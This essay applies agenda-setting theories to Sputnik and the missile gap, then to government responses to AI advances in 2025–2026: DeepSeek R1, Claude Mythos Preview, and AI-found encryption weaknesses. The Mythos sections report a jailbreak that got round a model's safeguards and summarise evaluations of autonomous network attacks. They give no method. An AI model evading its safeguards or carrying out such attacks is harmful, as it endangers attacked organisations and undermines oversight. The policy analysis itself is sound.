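Governments can work on only a few problems at a time, so a jump in capability competes with wars, prices and elections for officials' attention. Political scientists call the problems officials are seriously working on the *government agenda*. Four well-known theories explain how an issue gets onto this agenda, and each implies something about what happens after a jump.

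In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon described three mostly independent streams: problems that officials notice, proposals that specialists develop, and politics, which includes elections and officials' sense of the national mood. Policy changes when the three come together, usually briefly, in what Kingdon called a policy window. If this is right, governments respond to a jump mostly by adopting ideas that someone had already worked out, often for other reasons.

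Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) is about *focusing events*, such as earthquakes and oil spills. These events are sudden and uncommon, they do harm or show that greater harm could follow, and officials and the public learn of them at about the same time. Groups that already wanted change then use the event as evidence that change is needed. If Birkland is right, a jump that everyone can see should affect the government agenda more than an equally large one that few people can check.

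Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that a small circle of specialists usually controls a policy area and changes it little. Occasionally, new attention brings in outsiders who see the issue differently, and policy changes a lot in a short time. If they are right, most jumps in technology should change policy very little, and a few should lead governments to create institutions that last for decades.

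Anthony Downs described an *issue-attention cycle* in 1972. The public discovers a problem and becomes alarmed, realises how much it would cost to solve, and gradually loses interest. The agencies that governments set up in the meantime tend to survive. The theory predicts that public concern will peak soon after a jump and then decline, whether or not anyone has solved the problem.

One case isn't enough to choose between theories that overlap this much, and Sputnik is a biased test because it is famous for having changed policy. Commentators still call a rival's unexpected advance a "Sputnik moment", as many did with DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, in 2025. But Sputnik is unusually well documented, and some of the theories' predictions fit it better than others.

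### The missile in August and the satellite in October

The Soviet Union successfully tested its R-7 missile in August 1957 and announced the flight five days later. If the announcement was true, Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) would soon be able to reach American cities, but few people could verify it. When a congressional subcommittee asked the CIA's deputy director about the test, he could neither confirm nor deny it, according to *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017), an article in the CIA's own journal.

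Sputnik, launched on a similar rocket on 4 October, was much easier to verify than the missile test, because anyone with a shortwave radio could hear its signal as it passed overhead. Within a week the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told the *New York Times* that only technically ignorant people could still doubt the missile test. Congress and the press then turned on the administration, according to *Sputnik and the Race for Space*, a chapter on President Eisenhower's response published by Cornell University Press.

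The missile was more dangerous than the satellite, but the satellite caused the uproar. This supports Birkland's point about visible events. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Sputnik also confirmed the earlier missile test, so people were partly reacting to the missile.

The American delay in launching a satellite was short and partly deliberate. The deputy secretary of defence told Eisenhower that an Army rocket could have launched one a year or more earlier. Eisenhower had preferred a slower scientific project, Vanguard, which kept satellites separate from secret missile work. The first American satellite, Explorer, reached orbit four months after Sputnik. The Soviet lead in lifting power was much larger. Sputnik 2, launched in November, weighed 1,121 pounds, while the Vanguard satellite that reached orbit the following March weighed 3.5 pounds. Soviet engineers needed powerful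 rockets partly because they had not learned to make light instruments.

### A public calmer than Washington

Surveys from the time suggest that Americans reacted to Sputnik more calmly than the usual story of a horrified public implies. PBS's *Sputnik's Impact on America*, for example, quotes the historian Walter McDougall, who wrote that no event since Pearl Harbor had "set off such repercussions in public life".

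*American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958) summarizes a seminar held a year after the launch, at which the social psychologist Donald Michael reviewed surveys of the American public. Six months before Sputnik, half of Americans had never heard of an earth satellite. In Baltimore, about 17% of people had a realistic idea of what one was, and that figure hardly changed after the launch, despite an immense amount of popular science writing. Gallup found that only about half the public were surprised by the launch, which is understandable, since someone who has never heard of satellites has no expectation about which country will launch one first.

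In one national poll, 13% thought the United States had fallen dangerously behind, 36% that it was behind but would catch up, and 46% that it was at least level. In Minnesota, 65% thought the United States could launch its own satellite within 30 days, though it took about 120. Michael concluded that any trauma "occurred in Washington and not among the general public".

Michael thought officials judged public feeling by the amount of news coverage and what prominent commentators said. The *New York Times* gave Sputnik a rare three-row headline, while the *Milwaukee Sentinel* ran a short article on page three. Michael thought most Americans' attitude was closer to the Milwaukee paper's, but officials in Washington presumably read the *Times*. On 7 November Eisenhower told the National Security Council that, according to information received that day, "fear had pervaded the population of the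 United States". According to NASA's summary of an October 1957 US Information Agency report, "near-hysteria" in the United States also made friendly countries more worried. This looks like the social amplification that Kasperson and colleagues later described, with officials both receiving and strengthening the signal.

Raymond Bauer, another speaker at the seminar, had seen officials misjudge public opinion on trade. Nine-tenths of the letters Congress received about tariffs favoured protection, although polls showed majority support for the law that allowed tariff cuts. One congressman found support for protectionism at a weekday morning meeting, when few people other than business representatives could come.

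About half the country thought the United States was behind to some degree (the 13% plus the 36%), so the polls don't show indifference either. The journalist Samuel Lubell interviewed people in New Jersey who seemed unconcerned and found that they had misgivings. Wilkinson, in *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears about the Militarization of Outer Space*, found fear in newspapers, magazines and readers' letters, though some letters defended Eisenhower. Gresham (2015), in *The Missile Gap*, a sociology dissertation, argues that the crisis began with grassroots concern, which interested groups then used. Letters and front pages over-represent alarmed people, and some of the polls covered only one city or state. Most likely, many people were uneasy and few panicked.

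Historians also disagree about how much this unease moved Eisenhower. His approval fell from 79% in January 1957 to 57% in November, but the economy was weak and Little Rock, Arkansas, was in crisis over school desegregation. A survey by the pollster Claude Robinson found no further fall that could be blamed on Sputnik. Eisenhower told advisers that he did not want to spend money in response to public pressure. Yet he accepted a defence budget increase of about $2 billion, more than he thought necessary, and a larger federal role in education than he liked.

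Pressure did move Eisenhower, although it is hard to separate what the public felt from what Congress and the press claimed it felt. The historian Yanek Mieczkowski attributes the crisis to "elite voices". Robert Divine thinks Eisenhower's restraint was right but faults him for failing to reassure the country, which assumes that the country needed reassuring. In Kingdon's theory, a president acts on a sense of the national mood, and that sense can be wrong. Downs's cycle fits less well because it starts with an alarmed public.

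### Who was surprised

Eisenhower's advisers largely expected Sputnik's launch. In 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union had both announced that they would launch satellites during the International Geophysical Year, a research programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. In December 1955, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could orbit a simple satellite by 1958. In March 1957 they moved that estimate up to 1957.

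Ryan and Keeley call this *strategic warning*, which means knowing that an event is likely within some period. The CIA lacked *tactical warning*, which means knowing the date. In July 1957 Allen Dulles, the agency's director, wrote that the evidence was too thin even to give a probability for when the launch would come. A CIA report dated 30 September left the impression that the launch was not imminent. A review the following year acknowledged that analysts had said the Soviet Union could launch a satellite in 1957, but had never predicted that it would.

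Code and Dagger's *CIA to Release New Sputnik Documents* (2017) quotes intelligence historian Vince Houghton, who suspects that agencies sometimes produce such accounts to protect themselves. That is a fair worry about an article in a CIA journal, but the estimates that article cites predate the launch.

Advisers had also warned Eisenhower how people would react. In 1955 Nelson Rockefeller, a special assistant to the president, called launching a satellite "a race that we cannot afford to lose" because of the prestige at stake. Eisenhower seems to have discounted these warnings. Houghton suggests that he may have overlooked the public-relations problem because he knew so much about the real military balance.

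Most of Congress knew much less. The CIA had briefed a few senior members, but its records of briefings to the committee on atomic energy did not mention a Soviet satellite. One congressman who had probably heard nothing accused the CIA of being "asleep at the switch".

The best-informed people were therefore among the calmest, as one would expect if surprise causes alarm. But Eisenhower also had photographs from the secret U-2 spy plane, which showed that the Soviet Union was still testing its missiles and had not prepared to deploy them. Dulles suggested telling the public about the photographs, but Eisenhower refused to expose the programme. We cannot tell how much of his calm came from expecting the launch and how much from knowing that the danger was smaller than it looked.

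### What changed, and what was ready beforehand

Eisenhower saw that the alarm could be useful. Soon after the launch he told a group of scientists that people were now thinking about science, and that perhaps their alarm "could be turned to a collective result". Within a year, the government had made several large changes:

| Change | Date | What existed before Sputnik |
|---|---|---|
| A science adviser to the president | November 1957 | A science advisory committee in a less senior office |
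| Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), to direct military space work | February 1958 | Separate projects in the Army, Navy and Air Force |
| National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) | July 1958 | An aeronautics agency dating from 1915 |
| National Defense Education Act | September 1958 | A plan to improve mathematics and science teaching |
| About $2 billion more for defence | 1958 budget debate | Four missile programmes, and a committee already studying civil defence |

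The education act fits Kingdon's theory best. For two years, amendments on desegregation had complicated Eisenhower's proposals to pay for new classrooms. Marion Folsom, the secretary responsible for education, later recalled that he and Eisenhower had therefore decided before Sputnik to concentrate on mathematics and science. By the time Folsom took the plan to the cabinet, the satellite had given Congress a reason to pass it. Congress still replaced the plan's 10,000 scholarships a year with student loans.

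There was no policy for a civilian space agency before Sputnik, although the staff and buildings that became NASA already existed. Some senators wanted to put the Atomic Energy Commission in charge of space, and others wanted a new science department. Eisenhower at first preferred to leave space with the military, remarking that he didn't think "we have an enemy on the moon". His science advisers persuaded him to build a civilian agency out of the existing aeronautics one. ARPA was a response to the complaint that rivalry between the armed services had held up missile research. That complaint was common in 1957, but there is less evidence that anyone already had a finished proposal for the agency.

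The increase in defence spending came from a study that began before Sputnik. In April 1957 Eisenhower had appointed the Gaither Committee to study fallout shelters. The committee went well beyond that subject, and in November, with Sputnik 2 in orbit, it recommended spending an extra $3–5 billion a year and raising the planned number of American ICBMs from 80 to 600. The report leaked to the *Washington Post* within weeks.

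Baumgartner and Jones would predict this burst of new institutions, and NASA and ARPA (now DARPA) both outlived the alarm, as Downs would expect. But U.S. missile spending grew most steeply before Sputnik, from $3 million in 1953 to $1.4 billion in 1957, under a president whom critics accused of neglecting missiles.

### How 500 possible missiles became 500 expected ones

From 1958 to 1961 many Americans believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States. Their belief in this supposed *missile gap* was based in large part on a number that intelligence analysts had chosen arbitrarily.

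In the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (December 1957), analysts from several intelligence agencies asked whether the Soviet economy could support 500 ICBMs. They priced four ways of basing the missiles at between $2.2 billion and $3.5 billion, and judged all four affordable. They wrote that they had selected the figures "arbitrarily" and had no evidence that the Soviet Union was planning such a programme.

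A busy reader could miss the remark about evidence because it was in paragraph 31, in a long discussion, and the agencies also sent out the conclusions separately. In the conclusions, the analysts predicted that the Soviet Union would seek a "substantial" ICBM capability as rapidly as possible, and in a footnote they defined "substantial" as 500 missiles. Although they called the definition arbitrary, the two statements together read much like a forecast of 500 missiles.

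The analysts were more careful in 1958. In *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, which the State Department's Office of the Historian has since published, they wrote that the Soviet Union had the technical and industrial capability to put 500 ICBMs into operation in 1961, or in 1962 at the latest. They cautioned in a footnote that such numbers "do not represent an estimate of probable Soviet requirements or stockpiles".

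That summer Dulles briefed Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat who had long argued that the country was falling behind in missiles. In *Letter From Senator Symington to Eisenhower*, Symington then listed the figures that Dulles had given the Senate. Two to three years after acquiring their first ten ICBMs, he wrote, the Soviets "will have 500 operational ICBM's". The written estimate's uncertainty was lost in this account, which omits the footnote and presents a capability as a prediction. The letter doesn't show whether Dulles left out the caveat when speaking or Symington dropped it afterwards.

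Symington also gave an earlier date. In the summary of his letter, he wrote that the CIA expected 500 missiles "by 1960 or 1961", a year earlier than in the written estimate. He apparently used the shorter interval, two years, and allowed for a start in 1958, which the analysts had mentioned only as a possibility.

The press made the same change independently. According to the magazine article *The Growing Missile Gap*, the columnist Joseph Alsop published figures in July 1958 that gave the Soviet Union 100 ICBMs in 1959 and 500 in 1960. Those were the earliest dates the December 1957 estimate allowed for each number. In *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*, Kennedy (1958) said at one point that the critical years "would appear to be" 1960 to 1964, and later said simply that "The gap will begin in 1960."

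The comparison with American forces was also unfair. Symington set the 500 Soviet missiles against the 24 that the United States planned to have by 1960. The Soviet figure was a judgement of what the country could build if it tried very hard, while the American figure was an actual plan. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* describes this as comparing apples and oranges. A fairer comparison would have used the number of missiles the United States could build in an all-out effort, and the Gaither Committee had just recommended 600.

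The Air Force, the Democrats and Khrushchev all had reasons to prefer high estimates of Soviet missile numbers. The Air Force, which would operate the new American ICBMs, consistently gave the highest estimates, and Democrats could use the gap against Eisenhower's party in the 1960 election. Khrushchev claimed in 1959 that the Soviet Union was mass-producing ICBMs, and later told his son that the important thing was that Americans believed in Soviet power. These motives kept the issue on the government agenda for three years without another Soviet leap, longer than one would expect from events alone.

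### The correction and the count

Better evidence began to arrive in 1959. A panel of missile experts had expected the Soviet Union to carry out 30 to 40 ICBM tests by July, but it had carried out only 25 by late August. The panel concluded that the programme was moving at a deliberate pace, and the agencies dropped their earlier suggestion that it was a crash effort.

In January 1960 the new defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no missile gap. He explained that analysts now estimated what the Soviet Union intended to do rather than what it could do. The change was sensible, but a year earlier his predecessor had testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), recounts how Senator Lyndon Johnson then questioned CIA director Allen Dulles about why the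 "yardstick" had changed. Few people had understood that the old figures were only possibilities, so the correction looked like an election-year trick.

The new figures soon became flat predictions too. Time's *The Coming Missile Gap* told readers that the Soviet total in mid-1963 "will be" 400–500. They were also badly wrong, as analysts learned when they later worked out how many launchers the Soviet Union had really had:

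| Year | Alsop's figures, 1958 | Joint estimate, February 1960 | Air Force dissent, February 1960 | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 500 | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| 1961 | 1,000 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 |
| 1962 | 1,500 | 250–350 | 385 | 38 |
| 1963 | 2,000 | 350–450 | 640 | 91 |

(Alsop counted missiles in each year, and the other columns give missiles on launchers, or launchers, in the middle of it.)

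Even the careful estimate for 1961 was at least 35 times too high, so losing the caveats explains only part of the error. Analysts saw the Soviet Union still testing the R-7 and reasonably assumed that it would deploy the missile widely. But the R-7, which had carried Sputnik, was a poor weapon despite being a remarkable jump in capability. It was huge, needed elaborate support facilities, and ran on a fuel that crews could not keep in the missile for long. The Soviet government built only a few launch sites and waited for a better missile.

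The argument continued because the two sides interpreted the lack of evidence differently. By April 1960 analysts had checked about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the known test range. Air Force intelligence officers took this to mean that the others were missing something, which was possible because U-2 flights had not covered large parts of the Soviet Union. The flights stopped after Soviet forces shot down a U-2 on 1 May. In August the agencies could not agree on a single projection for mid-1963. The CIA's director chose 400, the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200, which was still more than twice the actual figure.

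Satellite photographs finally settled how many missiles the Soviet Union had. The secret CORONA programme produced its first usable pictures in August 1960 and clearer ones in the summer of 1961. Meanwhile, a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, had told the CIA and British intelligence that Khrushchev's large missile force hardly existed. Kennedy, who had campaigned on the gap, was president by the time *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961) reported a "sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25 launchers. Four days later Alsop, who in 1958 had given a figure of 1,000 Soviet ICBMs for 1961, told readers of the *Washington Post* that the Soviet Union had "well under 50".

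## Government responses to AI jumps in 2025 and 2026

When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, American officials learned of it when the public did. They learned of Claude Mythos Preview at least a week before Anthropic announced it in April 2026. Later that year, AI companies told them about weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet, months before the public found out.

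### DeepSeek and the $5.6 million model

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming, on 20 January 2025. Anyone could download it or use it in a free app. A week later the app was at the top of Apple's American download chart. That day Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost 17% of its market value, or nearly $600 billion, more than any American company had ever lost in a day. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment".

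DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for V3, the base model behind R1, at $5.6 million, based on an assumed rent of $2 an hour for each chip. It stated that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. The figure still worried investors, because AI companies might need far fewer chips if good models were that cheap.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that DeepSeek's V3 was roughly on the existing cost trend. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. American models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet were up to a year older than V3, so an equally good model should have cost a third to a quarter as much. V3 was also somewhat weaker, which he counted as another factor of two, so a cost about an eighth of Sonnet's would have been normal. Sonnet had cost a few tens of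 millions of dollars. If it cost $40 million, for example, the trend would put V3 at about $5 million.

Amodei ran a competing company, and the fourfold rate was his own guess. If costs normally fell only twofold a year, the expected saving over two years would be fourfold, and V3's lower cost would look like a real jump. But R1 was clearly not a jump in capability for the industry, because OpenAI had previewed o1 four months earlier. R1 surprised people who had thought Chinese companies were much further behind, or who noticed that OpenAI charged about 27 times as much for o1's output.

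The timing resembles that of the Soviet missile test and Sputnik. DeepSeek published V3 and its training cost in December 2024, but few people outside the field paid attention. The market fell a month later, after millions of people had tried its free app.

President Trump called DeepSeek's R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry, but said that cheaper AI would be good. Other official responses were quick and fairly narrow. The US Navy told its personnel within days not to use DeepSeek, Italy's data-protection regulator blocked the app on 30 January, and Taiwan and Australia soon banned it from government devices. Most of these measures dealt with privacy and security, especially what a Chinese company might do with users' data. A much weaker Chinese chatbot would have raised the same concern if people had used it.

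### Mythos and the bank chiefs

American officials had some warning about Mythos. In March 2026, Axios' *AI's looming cyber nightmare* reported that Anthropic was privately telling senior officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. *Fortune* had also obtained an unpublished Anthropic blog post that described the model as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities".

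Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave access only to its Glasswing partners and about 40 other organisations. It said the model had already found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, fewer than 1% of which had been fixed. On the same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, held an urgent private meeting with the heads of some of the largest American banks. Sullivan & Cromwell's memo *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) attributes the meeting to Anthropic's earlier discussions with the government. This is a reasonable inference, since officials could hardly have read the announcement and gathered the bankers within a few hours.

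Most foreign officials had only the announcement to go on. Finance ministers and central bankers met in Washington the following week for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. They had expected to discuss the Middle East, private credit and government debt, but concern over Mythos dominated the meetings, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called the model "a very serious challenge for all of us". Dan Katz, the IMF's deputy head, said cyber risk would be an essential part of the international agenda for the next few months.

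These officials agreed that the problem was urgent, but few could say how large it was. Several European regulators and executives complained that they knew too little about the model because they could not test it. One banker said the matter was obviously serious if Anthropic's description was true, but that it was "too early to know". Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said she didn't think any governance framework existed for such a model.

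### What the UK institute found

Britain was better placed than most countries because its AI Security Institute (AISI) could test Mythos Preview directly. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test. In one, a model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

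Mythos Preview was the only model to finish a simulated attack on a company's network, which it did in three of ten attempts. The attack had 32 steps, and AISI estimated that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

The same test can be described as the first time a model completed a full attack, which sounds like a sudden change, or as a rise from 16 to 22 in the average number of steps completed, which sounds like ordinary progress between two generations of a product. Ten attempts per model are also rather few for a claim about finishing the attack. If Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 had been equally likely to finish, and three of their twenty attempts had succeeded, all three would have been Mythos Preview's about 11% of the time by chance. The average number of steps is better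 evidence of a difference because it uses the progress made in every attempt.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. The simulated network had no human defenders and lacked some common security tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. In another simulation, which included industrial equipment, the model got stuck on the ordinary office systems, so the test provided little evidence about its skill with the equipment itself.

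However, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit on how much text it could process per attempt, so an attacker with a bigger budget might get further than AISI did.

In May, Reuters reported that security practitioners saw less danger in Mythos than officials did. One possible reason is that defenders already knew about more flaws than they could fix. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from IAPS, a think tank that wanted urgent government action, cites a survey of 150 operators of industrial systems in which only 15% installed security updates at least once a month. If an organisation takes months to fix a known flaw, thousands of new ones may not put it at much greater risk. Sullivan & Cromwell recommended precautions such as faster updates and tighter access controls, and acknowledged that none was new.

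IAPS replied that the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first confirmed use by attackers had fallen from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025, and to 20 hours by April 2026. Slow software updates are much more dangerous when attackers move that fast. But Mythos Preview can't have caused that fall, because hardly anyone had access to it before April. The practitioners may have been right that one model changed little, and the officials may also have been right that the general situation was getting worse.

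### What the officials were reacting to

American officials could have been responding to a measured jump in capability, to Anthropic's account of the model, or to the company's decision to restrict access. A published measurement is very unlikely to have caused their first response, because AISI published its results after the bank meeting and Epoch AI's estimate that the model was about seven months ahead of trend came in June. Some American authorities may have run private tests, since The Irish Times reported that they were believed to have access. Otherwise they had to rely on Anthropic, which knew the model best but also benefited if people thought it was powerful. IAPS noted that most evaluations of such models depend mainly on what the developer reports, and it recommended that the government build its own capacity to test them.

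Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is a rough comparison. It found more than 500 flaws in freely available software, and IAPS also called it a notable jump, yet it seems to have prompted no emergency meeting of bankers. Mythos Preview was more capable, but Anthropic also described it in much more alarming terms and refused to sell it to the public. Because all three things changed at once, the comparison can't separate their effects.

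The restricted release seems to have shaped what people worried about afterwards. On 1 May Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said banks of all sizes were concerned about access to the model. *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026) reports that at the end of the month Bailey said British banks had still not arranged access. A bank that could not use Mythos Preview had to assume its systems had flaws that others might find first. Anthropic's warnings are probably why American officials acted so early, and the restriction helped keep access an issue for weeks.

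### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic launched two models on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 did not have the same restrictions. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the American government ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model in the United States or abroad. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers.

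The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood that officials had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The company had watched a demonstration in which the method found a few minor flaws that were already known. It said that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

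This is one side's account, and officials may have had evidence they did not share. If it is right, the directive was a response to a weakness in the safeguards and had little to do with a further jump in capability. Anthropic argued that banning every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases, because no company knew how to make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

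The law firm Greenberg Traurig's memo *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls. The directive was also poorly targeted, because export controls restrict access by nationality and an American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one.

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, he lifted the controls on both models, subject to conditions that the government and Anthropic had negotiated. Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

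During this dispute, on 22 June, the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published an unusual joint warning about AI-powered cyberattacks. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. They named no AI company and told boards and executives to make sure their defences would work in a real incident.

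### The encryption warnings

Encryption protects bank logins, private messages and much else. Most of it relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve. Experts have long expected that a large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could solve some of these problems. Governments and companies have therefore been moving to *post-quantum cryptography*, which relies on different mathematics. By 2026 it seemed possible that AI would find weaknesses in the older methods first.

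The public had one early sign on 28 July 2026, when Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. The paper describes how Mythos Preview helped researchers find better attacks on a newly designed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

From the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, that their models were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics relevant to encryption. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The NSA feared, among other things, that China would steal the work.

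The public learned of this over one confusing week. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack related to the new post-quantum standards, and outside cryptographers judged the attack impractical. On 2 December the NSA and two other government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The three bodies said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day the NSA told the operators of classified and military networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods, and eight large technology companies backed the call.

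Anthropic's published paper was about the new encryption methods, which the government was urging everyone to adopt, while the secret findings were about the old ones. Someone who confused the two could conclude that nothing was safe. The government's two messages, that the threat was distant and that the work was urgent, could both be true even though they seemed to conflict. Large organisations need years to replace their encryption, and a spy can record messages today to decrypt later.

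Investors had little information, and bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that, according to experts, there was no evidence of AI having cracked modern encryption, but businesses should still adopt the new methods quickly. By the weekend officials were trying to calm people down, and one told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, that "people don't need to hoard food."

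Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement on 5 December. According to Anthropic (2026), researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the internet's encryption while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses had always existed, did not affect the American post-quantum standards, and were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies would not publish their methods, had restricted access to the findings, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also planned to replace their own encryption by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

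Neither company nor the government named the affected methods. The security expert Soghoian criticised this silence in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026). People had to guess from fragments, such as which methods the NSA had told operators to remove, and Soghoian worried that they would rush through expensive upgrades and break important systems. Eisenhower faced a similar choice over the U-2 photographs, but revealing those would have reassured people. Naming the weak methods might not have calmed anyone, and it might have shown attackers where to look.

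### The reported pause

The *New York Times* reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency wanted any further work to stay within a small team that coordinated with it, according to Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026). Reuters then reported that Google had paused too. Reuters' sources said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google's had nearly stopped in November, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

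All of these reports rely on anonymous sources. The joint statement of 5 December doesn't mention a pause, and *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency disputed this on 8 December. Several news organisations have described such a request, so something like it probably happened, but it is unclear how binding it was or how fully each company complied.

Reuters' sources also said the NSA was considering lasting rules. People in the AI industry might need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the agency would see important findings first, and companies would have to limit what their customers' models could do in this area. These would be the strictest American limits on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and eventually failed to control the export of encryption programs.

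OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast broadcast on 6 December that the government was right to make such decisions because it had such a strong interest in encryption. But the day before, OpenAI and Anthropic had jointly endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) quotes industry figures and independent experts who also thought that controls would harm national security.

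The case against a long pause looks fairly strong. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If that lead applies to cryptography, the pause had used up most of it. Clearance rules could also shut out the foreign experts American companies employ. A short pause is easier to justify, since it gives defenders time to start replacing weak methods before anyone publishes or steals an attack. Its value depends on how quickly they use that time. Quantum computers had already given organisations a reason to replace the old methods, but the government did not tell the public until 2 December that AI made the work more urgent.

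### Earlier warnings and less evidence

| | DeepSeek R1 | Claude Mythos Preview | Encryption weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| When American officials knew | With the public, January 2025 | By March 2026 | From summer 2026 |
| How the public found out | By using the model | A leak in March, then the announcement on 7 April | A government warning on 2 December |
| Early official action | Bans on use, within days | Meeting with bank chiefs on the day of the announcement | A reported pause from October |
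| What outsiders could test | The whole model | The model, if Anthropic gave them access | Almost nothing |

With each successive case, American officials knew more in advance and the public could check less. With only three cases, this could easily be chance, or a result of the subject, since governments have always been secretive about codes. Still, the pattern makes public alarm a poor guide to the size of the advance. The model that caused the largest market fall was no more capable than one OpenAI already had. Nobody outside the companies and the government can say how large the jump in code-breaking was, because there is no public metric for it.

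### From single decisions to standing rules

By early July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft had agreed to let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation review their models, and officials were pressing Meta to do the same. Kutler and Weldon describe the arrival of Mythos as a turning point for an administration that had preferred to leave AI companies alone. Mythos can't fully explain the agreements, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already signed testing agreements with the center's predecessor in August 2024.

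The reviews seem to have restricted what companies could release. OpenAI needed clearance to offer even a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, and Altman said this was not quite the process the company thought best. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that the NSA examines unreleased ones more thoroughly than the public knows. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime, but calls the government's handling of the encryption problem smart and proactive. Secrecy lets reviewers examine dangerous details that they couldn't in a public review, but outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers treat companies equally, or whether a rejected model was more dangerous than an approved one.

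In cryptography, President Trump had already signed an executive order in June to speed up the government's move to post-quantum methods. The agencies said in their 2 December statement that the administration accelerated the move further as AI improved. According to VandeHei, the companies' disclosures led the NSA to issue its public warning sooner than even the companies had expected. As with the education act after Sputnik, the alarm added urgency to a plan that officials had first made for another reason, in this case quantum computers.

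The broadest new arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with Trump on 29 September. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The companies signed the accord three months after the government lifted the controls on Fable 5, when they were already briefing officials about encryption. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't show that either episode led to the accord. VandeHei makes the narrower claim that the NSA's hidden role in AI safety almost certainly helped Jay Clayton, who oversees the agency as director of national intelligence, become head of the task force on AI.

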